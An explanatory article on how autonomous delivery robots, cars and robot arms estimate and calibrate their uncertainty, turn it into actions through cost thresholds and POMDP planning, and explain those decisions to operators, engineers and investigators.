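# Explaining the decisions of autonomous systems that act on uncertainty estimates

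## What it means for a system to act on uncertainty

Self-driving cars, drones and delivery robots have to act on incomplete information about their surroundings. Many of them compute an uncertainty estimate, which is a number, distribution or set expressing how uncertain the system is about the world or about its own output. They use it to decide whether to carry on, slow down, look again or call for a person. Explaining why the system acted as it did requires describing both how uncertain it was and what it was uncertain about. Research on the subject falls between robotics, where engineers have long planned under uncertainty, and explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the outputs of learned models understandable to people.

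A delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at dusk. A parked van ahead hides most of a dark shape, which may be a crouching person or a stack of boxes. The robot can go on, stop, or ask a remote employee to look at the camera picture and pick a path.

According to Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* (2026), almost every delivery robot company runs robots that drive themselves, with human supervisors stepping in only when necessary. According to The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026), the food delivery platform Baemin's robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention, and one operator oversees more than 20 of them, up from two or three at first. The robots travel more than 7,000 kilometers a month, so the remaining 0.8% is about 56 kilometers. Mistakes can be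 serious. Engadget mentions a man in New Jersey who suffered a broken shoulder and a head injury after a delivery robot hit his bike.

### From sensor to action

Driving software usually consists of a chain of parts, which Huang and Chen (2020) list in *Autonomous Driving with Deep Learning*. Perception finds and labels objects, localization works out where the vehicle is, prediction estimates how the objects will move, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. The vehicle then moves, the sensors take in a new scene, and the chain runs again.

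Uncertainty arises at every stage. The van blocks the camera and the light is poor, so the sensors capture little information. Suppose that perception then assigns a 40% probability to "person" and 60% to "boxes". (If the software is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches actual frequency, about 40 in every 100 such shapes turn out to be people.) Prediction adds more uncertainty, because a person in that spot might have a 30% chance of stepping out in the next few seconds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 12% chance that somebody walks into the robot's path.

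Suppose perception passes on only its best guess, "boxes". Boxes do not move on their own, so the robot drives on at full speed. Every later stage works correctly on what it receives, but none of them receives the 12%.

McAllister, Gal and colleagues base their argument in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017) on the danger of losing uncertainty information between components. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car approaches an intersection while an oncoming car prepares to turn across its path, and the perception system misses both the turn signal and the other car's position in the turning lane. If perception passes on only hard labels, the prediction system gets no sign of a turn, whereas probabilities would still let it estimate some chance of one, so the car can brake. They also cite the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which the perception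 system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and the error passed directly to motion planning.

McAllister and colleagues proposed Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that make a neural network output probabilities reflecting both the limits of what it has learned and the noise in its input. They wanted every component to accept such probabilities as input and produce them as output. They also considered safety, interpretability (telling people what the vehicle observes and why it acts) and compliance (following the passenger's wishes and the law) together, though others had mostly treated them separately. Safety and interpretability are closely connected because later stages cannot report uncertainty that the perception stage has discarded. McAllister and colleagues acknowledged that much of this did not yet exist. They knew of no work on scene prediction with uncertain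 inputs, and they warned that the available approximations can understate a model's uncertainty.

The robot must eventually use its probabilities to choose a single action. It does this with a rule that weighs the estimate against the consequences of being wrong in either direction. A rule based only on avoiding collisions would keep the vehicle parked permanently. The chosen action also changes what information the robot has. If it creeps half a meter to the left, its camera may pick up a shoe or the corner of a carton, and the 40% estimate may rise to 95% or fall to 2%. The robot's options therefore include moving to get a better view and asking the helper.

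Some systems have no such chain. In an end-to-end design, one network maps sensor data directly to steering and braking, and there is no intermediate point where anyone could read off the 40% unless the designers build one in. McAllister and colleagues recommended doing so by training the network to produce readable intermediate outputs, such as a depth map, alongside its driving commands.

### Two sources of doubt

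Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the situation itself, and more training data would not remove it. For example, watching a million coin tosses does not help anyone predict the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a player who must choose among several roulette wheels without knowing how each one works. Each spin is random, but the player could reduce their ignorance about the wheels by watching them.

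The van causes aleatoric uncertainty for the delivery robot because it hides the part of the shape needed to identify the object. Training the model on ten times as many pictures would not remove this uncertainty, since that part would still be missing from the image. If the robot instead had a clear, well-lit view of a person in a kind of mascot costume that never appeared in the training pictures, the uncertainty would be epistemic.

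A better view may resolve the uncertainty behind the van within a second, but with the costume it only gives a sharper picture of something the model has never learned to recognize. The robot can stop or ask the helper, who can recognize a costume, but the lasting fix is to retrain the model on such cases or keep the robot away from street festivals. Someone told only that "confidence was low" cannot know which of these responses is needed.

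The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest, because what counts as irreducible depends on what the analysis takes as given. As *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, even a coin toss can be predicted better than chance once one knows the full physical state of the coin. The better view works for the same reason, since doubt about the shape that is irreducible given this one picture may be reducible given the next.

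Retraining on more data of the same sort can leave epistemic uncertainty unchanged, as Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. In the proof's construction, all the training data come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips, but the question concerns a second region, where a hidden fact fixes the outcome. No amount of data from the first region reveals that fact, though a single observation from the second would. Young also covers the less extreme case in which the second region appears rarely in the data. If it makes up one sample in a thousand, a few hundred samples barely reduce the uncertainty. So another year of deliveries on streets without festivals will probably teach the robot very little about mascots, and retraining has to use data from somewhere else.

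It is also unclear whether a system can tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) reviewed the competing definitions in *Position* and found that they contradict each other even in toy cases. Consider a learner that has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, one certain of "yes" and the other certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if defined as the number of models that remain. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations of between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so a system that reports them separately might be giving almost the same information twice.

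The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is still useful to someone who must act, but it has to be used differently. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) starts from the decision and its consequences, which seems right for a robot. The practical question is what would resolve the uncertainty, and a robot can partly answer it by moving a little and checking whether its estimate changes. Kirchhof and colleagues, who write about chatbots, want a system to tell the user why it is uncertain, what the options are and what further information would help. The same explanation could be useful to a remote helper looking at a dark shape behind a van.

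### Explaining an action that came from doubt

Suppose the robot stops and calls the helper, and somebody later asks why. The robot called because the model was uncertain whether the object was boxes or a person. If the model had been certain of boxes, the robot would have kept going. If it had been certain of a person, the robot would have stopped and waited for the person to move. An explanation that names only an object therefore leaves out the cause of the call. "The model detected a pedestrian" would also be false, because the model's best guess was boxes.

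The false answer also does harm later, because an engineer who believes it will check the recording, find boxes, log a false detection and perhaps make the detector less sensitive to people. Given the true answer, the engineer would instead have examined how the robot approaches parked vans.

An explanation like "the model saw a pedestrian" can be read from the model itself or produced separately. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a short program, is one that a person can read and follow, so the model is the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account that a person or other software produces for a model that people cannot read directly. Sidewalk robots are moving towards models of this second kind. Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 of these robots, has relied on navigation logic that its engineers wrote by hand. Boursorama's *Serve Robotics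 lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides* reports that in December 2026 the company presented a learned model, which by its own figures cut human interventions by a third and raised speed in crowded places by more than half. With hand-written logic, an engineer can look up the line that made the robot stop, even if the whole program has grown too long for anyone to follow.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the decision. A post-hoc explanation can sound plausible without being faithful. For example, people are unlikely to question "The model saw a pedestrian" because it is plausible, even if something else produced the decision.

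*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) argues that people need explanations and uncertainty estimates together, because an explanation shows what a system has learned and an uncertainty estimate shows what it has not. Its example is a military analyst who relies on a neural network to identify enemy vehicles. In one case, the explanation shows that the network based its answer on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and so discounts the answer. In another case, the camouflage is unlike anything in the training data. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst here, because highlighting part of the image would suggest that the network's internal representation of it is meaningful when it is not. The analyst can tell from the high epistemic uncertainty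 not to rely on the answer.

Tomsett and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived, and their article makes an argument without testing it in an experiment. The analyst also has more time than a robot's helper. Still, the point applies to the robot on the pavement. A picture with the dark shape highlighted may look much the same whether the model gave "person" a probability of 40% or 95%. Tomsett and colleagues hoped to achieve trust calibration, a match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is at that moment. They also noted that hardly anyone had yet tried to explain the causes of a model's uncertainty, for instance whether an input contains something new or only a new combination of familiar things.

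### Who needs the explanation

Two accidents in Chicago show how much an explanation depends on who is asking for it. On March 22, 2026, a Serve robot went through the glass of a bus shelter, and two days later a Coco Robotics robot did the same elsewhere in the city. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) reports that Serve's chief executive said three sensors had failed at once. By Coco's account, dull light had made the glass hard to detect, and a remote operator had chosen to steer around a post and through the shelter.

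The remote operator has to choose a path, often for a robot that nobody was watching a moment earlier. According to The Korea Times, the monitoring system in Seoul gives operators a task only when a robot needs one, so they arrive with no memory of the scene. They need to know which part of the picture is uncertain. Coco's operator saw a way through a bus shelter and took it. A label over the shelter reading "depth unknown here" might have changed that choice, though that is a guess. Coco responded with a rule that its robots never travel through bus shelters, however clear the way looks.

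When a self-driving car can hand back control, the driver may have only seconds to decide whether to take over, which leaves time for only the most basic explanation, such as where to look. A passenger without a steering wheel has more time to decide whether to stay calm, ask for a gentler ride, or use the service again. McAllister and colleagues imagined a passenger asking why the car had suddenly shifted left and hearing that it was giving a cyclist more room. A similar explanation involving uncertainty would be that the car slowed because it could not see past a van.

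The source of the uncertainty matters most when engineers decide what to change. After the first crash, Serve changed the rule for acting by slowing its robots near bus shelters. A doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania is working on an ultrasonic sensor, which would change what the robots can detect, since sound does not pass through glass. Engineers could also add more training pictures of clean glass, but this might not help much if the glass is barely visible in them. Uncertainty estimates can help identify such trouble spots in advance. McAllister and colleagues show a depth-estimation system that misjudges the transparent window of a parked car and has high uncertainty in the same place.

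Last, an investigator or insurer must decide whether the fault lies with the sensors, the model, the rule or the operator. The two Chicago crashes looked alike from the street, but the companies attributed them to quite different causes. To check those accounts, an investigator would need the system's estimates from the seconds before each impact and a record of what the operator's screen showed.

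## How a robot estimates its uncertainty and how the figure is checked

The delivery robot gave "person" a probability of 40%. Most image classifiers produce such numbers in a final step that turns raw scores into values that add up to one and look like probabilities. In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) surveyed the methods available for self-driving cars and warned that these numbers are often high when the answer is wrong, especially in scenes unlike the training data. A single network also does not show how much its answer would have changed if training had gone slightly differently.

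### Comparing several models

Engineers can estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble. They train the same network several times from different random starting values, so that each copy fits the data differently. At run time, every copy processes the same picture, and the software averages their outputs. The spread of those outputs is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. It is usually small for pictures like those in the training set, because all the copies were fitted to similar examples, but it may be large for something the training data didn't cover, such as a mascot costume.

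The theory behind this is Bayesian. Training normally ends with one setting of the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian network instead has a probability distribution over all possible settings, given the data, and averages their predictions in proportion to their probability:

p(answer | picture, data) = ∫ p(answer | picture, weights) × p(weights | data) d(weights)

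Nobody can calculate this integral for a network with millions of weights, so engineers approximate it with a few samples. The members of an ensemble can serve as those samples. Monte Carlo dropout gets them from a single network by switching off some of its units at random, running the picture through, and repeating with different units off.

In their survey, Arnez and colleagues rated the calibration of ensembles as good and that of dropout as fair. An ensemble of five networks needs five times the memory and computing of one. Dropout avoids the extra memory but still has to run the network many times per picture, and a moving vehicle may not have time for that.

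Robots that output movements instead of labels need a different way to measure disagreement. Many now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Some VLAs start from random numbers and adjust them step by step until they form a short sequence of movements. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, trained two copies of such a model and measured how far their adjustments differed at each step. They tested this on a real robot arm, with tasks such as stacking bowls and putting a Lego brick in a drawer. Two copies detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 73%, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. This added 89 milliseconds to each round of action generation. Four copies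 raised the balanced accuracy to 78% and the delay to 251 milliseconds.

Agreement between copies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because separately trained networks often learn similar functions. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that needs only one network. The method uses the network's internal representation to measure how far the robot's current observation lies from those in its training demonstrations. In LIBERO, a widely used simulation of household manipulation tasks, it did about as well as a two-copy ensemble and was up to 50 times faster.

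Keller and colleagues also found that a plain count of training demonstrations per task tracked success about as well as any of the uncertainty scores. Its rank correlation with success was 0.82, against 0.75 for the method of Römer and colleagues and 0.77 for the better of their own. The scores mostly reflected which tasks the robot had practiced. Among attempts at the same task, the best scores ranked failures above successes only 54% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was partly due to luck, since 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated attempts from the same starting situation. So when a robot asks for help, "it has had little practice at this task" is a better-supported explanation than "this attempt was going wrong".

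### Splitting the total

An ensemble also allows engineers to divide the uncertainty into its two kinds. They measure it as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50%, about 0.47 bits at 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. The standard split, which Römer and colleagues also start from, is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

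The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the models is the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that remains in each model's prediction. The mutual information is the epistemic part. It measures how much one would learn about the answer by finding out which model is correct, and it is zero when all the models agree.

Suppose that ten networks process the picture of the dark shape and their average probability for "person" is 50%. That average is compatible with very different ensembles:

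| Probability of "person" from each network | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Five give 20%, five give 80% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Five give 0%, five give 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first case, every network's output indicates that the picture is inconclusive, so the robot should look for a better view. In the last case, every network makes a confident prediction but half of them are wrong, so the engineers should collect more training data of the relevant sort.

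The split cannot reveal a mistake that all ten networks share. If they all give "boxes" 100% for a crouching mascot, every number in the row is zero. The last row also resembles a toy case in which Kirchhof and colleagues found that different definitions of epistemic uncertainty lead to opposite conclusions. The entropy split uses the definition based on disagreement.

### Checking the figure against what happened

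Calibration is how closely a robot's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. For a perfectly calibrated robot, P(success | stated confidence = c) = c for every value of c. No robot makes enough attempts at exactly 83% confidence, for example, to check this directly, so engineers group attempts with similar confidence into bins. For each bin, they calculate the gap between average confidence and actual success rate. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin.

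For example, suppose a robot makes 200 deliveries. It reports 90% confidence for 100 of them and completes 70, a gap of 20 percentage points. It reports 60% confidence for the other 100 and completes 60, so the gap is zero. The calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 percentage points.

Suppose an operator reads, "The robot went ahead because it was 90% sure it could pass," but the robot succeeds in only 70% of such cases. The operator will expect about 10 failures in 100 cases, but there will be 30. If the operator's rule is to step in whenever the risk of failure exceeds 20%, they will stay out when they should act. The explanation may still be faithful, because the software did compute 0.9 and that number did trigger the action. An explanation that quotes a number needs to be faithful, and the number also needs to be calibrated. A more useful version would add the record: "In past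 cases with this reading, it succeeded 70% of the time."

A robot's estimates can be well calibrated and still not help people decide which deliveries to watch. If it states 70% before every delivery and succeeds 70% of the time, it has no calibration error, but it gives risky and safe deliveries the same estimate. The Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate likely successes from likely failures. A robot that states 90% before each of 100 deliveries and completes 70 scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Of this, 0.04 is the squared calibration gap, and the remaining 0.21 comes from giving every delivery the same estimate. Always stating 50% would also score 0.25.

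Engineers can often repair the first fault by fitting a curve that converts stated confidence into the success rate observed on held-out attempts, so that a stated 90% becomes 70% if the robot succeeded 70% of the time. The repair holds only for conditions like those in the held-out data. The same kind of fitting can convert other scores into probabilities, but without it a score only ranks cases. Römer and colleagues call their disagreement score well calibrated because tasks with higher scores have lower success rates. That would justify telling an operator that the robot's confidence is lower than usual, but not that it is 90%.

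### Building a list with a known error rate

Split conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide which answers to include in a list, called a prediction set, so that the list contains the right one at a chosen rate. It does not change the model's probabilities. To get a rate of 90%, for example, engineers might use 99 labeled pictures that played no part in training.

1. They run the model on each picture and calculate a score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the model gave the correct label 95%, the score is 0.05. If it gave it 20%, the score is 0.80.
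2. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new picture, the software lists every label whose score would be 0.65 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 35%.

The dark shape gets 40% for "person" and 60% for "boxes", so both labels go on the list. A clearly visible carton gets 95% for "boxes", so only that label goes on its list. A robot can ask for help when a list has more than one label.

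The new picture's correct label also has a score, though nobody knows the label yet. If the new picture is of the same sort as the 99, that score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined order (ignoring ties). In the first 90 places, the score is no larger than the cut-off, so the correct label is on the list. The list therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of containing the correct label.

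*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) gives the general rule. With n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With only eight cases, the cut-off would be the ninth score, which does not exist, so it is set to infinity and every label goes on the list.

The argument holds even for a poor model, which still reaches 90% but with lists too long to be of much use.

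The guarantee holds on average over cases. Suppose that one picture in ten is taken at dusk, and that the list contains the right label 95% of the time in daylight but only 45% at dusk. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, even though the list misses the right label more than half the time at dusk. An explanation can therefore give 90% as the method's success rate on cases like those tested, but not as the chance of success for the van and the dark shape. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 pictures, the true rate for a particular set will typically be within about three points of 90%.

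The other condition is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. More exactly, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Moving a camera to a new town breaks this condition, and so does heavy winter snow. Lyu and colleagues use the method to put an upper limit on how far a robot's proposed movement departs from what a human expert would have done. They claim the guarantee only for conditions like those of calibration and treat their trials on a physical robot as an empirical test.

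### How well robot models are calibrated

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured calibration for four VLAs on LIBERO tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer. These VLAs choose each movement from a fixed menu. OpenVLA, for example, makes seven choices at each step, including how far to move in each direction and whether to close the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options and took the result as the robot's confidence that it would complete the task. They recorded it before the first movement and compared it with the outcome over 500 attempts per group of tasks. These are some of the results:

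| Model | Task group | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6% | 4.6 points |
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 6.0 points |
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 82.8% | 8.8 points |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 75.8% | 15.1 points |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 53.2% | 38.1 points |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 16.2 points |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 21.0 points |

OpenVLA was worst calibrated on the tasks it failed most often. If all of its calibration error on the long tasks was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91% while its success rate was 53%. UniVLA and NORA were underconfident. UniVLA succeeded 97% of the time, which leaves almost no room for overconfidence, so nearly all of its calibration error must be underconfidence. An operator who relied on its confidence estimates would step in too often.

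The wording of the instruction also affected the confidence figure. Zollo and Zemel generated 20 rewordings of each instruction ("lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl") and averaged the confidence over them, while the robot still acted on the original. The error in OpenVLA's confidence on the Spatial tasks fell from 8.8 points to 5.3. Some of the doubt in the original figure apparently came from the wording, so anyone who quoted that figure in an explanation would wrongly present this doubt as doubt about the bowl.

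All of this was done in simulation, and robot models have since improved. According to *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026), current models succeed at nearly every task in standard benchmarks such as LIBERO. UniVLA and NORA show that a high success rate does not determine how well a model is calibrated.

### One step and the whole task

The probabilities that Zollo and Zemel averaged describe the next movement, and the chance of completing the task can be much lower. If a task takes 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

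A robot's uncertainty about its next action can be higher than the risk that the task will fail. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that moves with nothing in its gripper. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the empty gripper at random, the model will learn to assign a 50% probability to each action, even though the task will succeed either way.

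The two figures differ most after something has gone wrong. In one of Zollo and Zemel's simulated episodes, a robot told to put a wine bottle on a rack knocked it over and could not recover. At that point, a model can assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task has failed. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration generally improved until about halfway through a task, as the robot saw more, and then leveled off or got worse. Someone reading "95% confident" on a screen near the end of a task needs to know whether the 95% refers to the next movement or to the whole task.

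Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a separate small network to estimate, at every step, the chance that the whole task will succeed. They used temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that trains the estimate at each step to match the estimate at the next step. Only the last estimate is trained directly on the final result, whereas the more obvious method would train the estimates at every step of recorded attempts to predict that result. They proved that the estimate with the lowest possible Brier score is what reinforcement learning calls the value function, the expected future reward, which reinforcement learning methods already estimate well.

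On tasks that the small network had not seen, the running average of OpenVLA's probabilities had a Brier score of 0.356 in LIBERO, worse than always predicting 50%. A network trained in the obvious way on the same probabilities scored 0.206, and temporal-difference training lowered this to 0.197. The gain was larger on a real WidowX arm, from 0.344 to 0.192. In simulation, most of the improvement came from training on task outcomes at all. On a second real robot, a Franka arm, the best score was 0.215. The Franka data contain equal numbers of successes and failures, and always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25, so the estimate was only modestly informative.

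They then used conformal prediction to decide when the estimate is low enough to stop the robot. They set the alarm threshold using only successful attempts, so the method guarantees only that a successful attempt will avoid a false alarm at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, and even an alarm that never sounds would satisfy it.

### When conditions change

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also applied the estimator they had trained on OpenVLA in LIBERO directly to the WidowX arm. It ranked failures above successes about 54% of the time, which is close to chance. Its Brier score was 0.413, where lower is better and a constant estimate of 50% would score 0.25. An engineer who quotes a calibration result therefore has to name the robot and setting it came from.

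Smaller changes also cause problems. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) builds on SAFE, an existing failure detector that uses a VLA's internal state to compute a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal cut-off. The study trained the detector and set its cut-off on data that also included attempts with distracting objects on the table or reworded instructions. It then tested the detector under harder changes, including new objects and different lighting, and measured performance by F1, averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right.

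On a real robot running the vision-language-action model π0-FAST, the failure detector's F1 score rose from 0.75 to 0.81. With a related model, π0, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But because more than half the attempts failed, an alarm that sounds on every attempt would have scored 0.77 and 0.73 on the same two tests. F1 overrates such an alarm, which is useless to an operator because they would have to attend every run. Even so, the π0 detector missed too many failures for an operator to assume that a run was going well because no alarm had sounded.

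Scarce data may be part of the reason. For π0, the original detector had only 14 successful real attempts to set its cut-off from. By the rule above, a 90% target with 14 cases gives position 13.5, which rounds up to 14. The cut-off is therefore the largest score, and one odd attempt can determine it. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. Adding more kinds of variation, such as new lighting and table textures, generally made detection worse than using only distracting objects and rewordings.

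If a robot's motors begin to respond more weakly or with a delay, the camera image taken before the robot moves does not change, so an uncertainty estimate computed from that image does not change either. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* proposes that the robot make a few short test movements before it starts work. The software estimates the strength, delay and drift of the motors from the way the arm responds, and corrects for them.

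## How an estimate becomes an action, and what an explanation must therefore contain

The delivery robot estimates a 40% probability that the dark shape behind the van is a person. A device that only counted passers-by could log the shape as boxes, since boxes are more likely. The robot needs a different rule, because mistaking a person for boxes is much worse than the reverse.

### What each mistake costs

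Suppose that a needless stop has a loss of 1, hitting a person has a loss of 99, and asking the remote helper has a loss of 0.3, mostly for the helper's time. Stopping for a real person and driving past boxes both have a loss of 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the helper is always right and that if a person is there and the robot keeps going, it will hit them.

The expected cost of an action is its average cost over many situations like this one. With p as the probability of a person, the three actions cost:

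- going on: 99 × p
- stopping: 1 × (1 − p)
- asking: 0.3

Without a helper, the robot should stop when p is above 1%, because 1 − p is then less than 99p. With a helper, it should go on when p is below about 0.3% (99p < 0.3), stop when p is above 70% (1 − p < 0.3), and ask the helper when p is in between.

| Probability of a person | Going on | Stopping | Asking | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
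| 0.1% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | go on |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | ask |
| 40% | 39.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | ask |
| 80% | 79.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | stop |

When its estimate is 40%, the robot asks the helper. Suppose the loss from asking rises to 0.7 during the dinner rush because other robots are waiting for the helper. Stopping still has an expected loss of 0.6, so the robot stops. The shape and the estimate are the same, and only the loss from asking has changed. If that loss were above 0.99, the robot would never ask, because going on or stopping would always have a lower expected loss.

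The helper's reliability matters too. If the helper overlooks one person in 100 and waves the robot on, the expected loss from asking is 0.3 + 0.01 × 99 × p, or about 0.70 when p is 40%. Stopping is the better choice there, and the upper limit for asking falls from 70% to about 35%. Doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer defined two thresholds, one between ruling out a disease and testing for it, and another between testing and starting treatment. Both depend on the test's accuracy.

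Software has used this calculation for decades. LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant, read each email its user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment, depending on that probability. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows that the thresholds between these actions follow from the value of each outcome and move when those values change. For example, failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the assistant should act at a lower probability.

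LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz noted that such a choice still implies a judgment about how bad each outcome would be, even if nobody has written it down. For a robot without a helper, a stopping threshold of t implies that hitting a person is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless stop. An engineer who picks 10% because it gives smooth rides has treated hitting a person as nine times as bad as a needless stop, perhaps without noticing.

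Between the thresholds, the exact estimate does not affect the action. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about a rule that Chow published in 1970, for a classifier that may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 for declining and 1 for a wrong answer, the classifier answers "yes" at any probability above 80%, whether 88% or 96%. Similarly, a rough estimate is enough to explain why the robot asks at 5% or 60%, but near the thresholds of 0.3% and 70%, a small error in the estimate could change the action.

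### Moving to get a better view

The robot can also edge forward. In this example, doing so is harmless but carries a delay penalty of 0.05, and from the new position the camera detects a shoe-like shape for 97% of crouching people and 3.4% of stacks of boxes. By Bayes' rule, detecting the shape raises the estimated probability that the object is a person from 40% to 95%, and not detecting it lowers the probability to 2%. The chance of detecting it is 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 3.4%, or about 41%.

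At 95% the robot would stop, with an expected loss of 0.05. At 2% it would still ask, because 2% is well above the 0.3% limit for going on. Edging forward therefore has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.41 × 0.05 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 0.25, which is slightly lower than the expected loss from asking at once.

Without the helper, the same move is worthless, because the robot would stop whether its new estimate was 95% or 2%. Its expected loss after looking is 0.60, the same as for stopping immediately, and the move adds 0.05. Information has value to the robot only if some possible result would change its action. If a longer move that also added 0.05 could bring the estimate down to 0.1%, the robot would sometimes be able to drive on, and the total expected loss of edging forward would be only about 0.13, with or without a helper.

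A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends this reasoning to many steps. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, define it by eight parts:

- the possible states of the world, S (a person or boxes, and where the robot is)
- the actions, A (go on, stop, ask, edge forward)
- the observations, O (a shoe, no shoe)
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a turns state s into state s′
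- Z(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o in the new state
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s (here, minus the cost)
- b₀, the initial belief, which is a probability for every possible state
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight

After each action and observation, the planner updates its belief:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

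The sum predicts where the action has led, and Z then weights each possible state by how well it fits the observation. A policy assigns an action to every belief. The planner looks for the policy π with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

V(b₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ | b₀, π ]

Edging forward has no special bonus in this formula. It scores well only when the beliefs it leads to allow cheaper actions later.

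Finding the exact best policy is generally intractable, so robots approximate it while they operate. Hoerger and colleagues' planner draws possible states from the current belief, with a person in some and boxes in others. It simulates actions and observations from each state, running up to 60,000 simulations in parallel, and passes the results back up the search tree to score each possible first action. The robot takes the action with the highest score, observes, updates its belief and plans again.

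Some faster planners ignore the value of information. Researchers often test planners on the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them, and can either open a door or listen. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) shows that two common shortcuts fail this test because they assume the agent cannot change its uncertainty, and so give listening no value. A good policy listens until the belief crosses a threshold. In the version used in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020), listening costs 1 and the agent should be at least 90% sure where the tiger is before it opens a door. If its hearing is right 85% of the time, one roar makes it 85% sure, and a second from the same side makes it 97% sure. *Convex Is Back* (2025) points out that over repeated games, the best threshold depends on how accurate the hearing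 is. Improving the agent's hearing can therefore change when it acts, even if the cost of each outcome stays the same.

### Hidden road users and rare events

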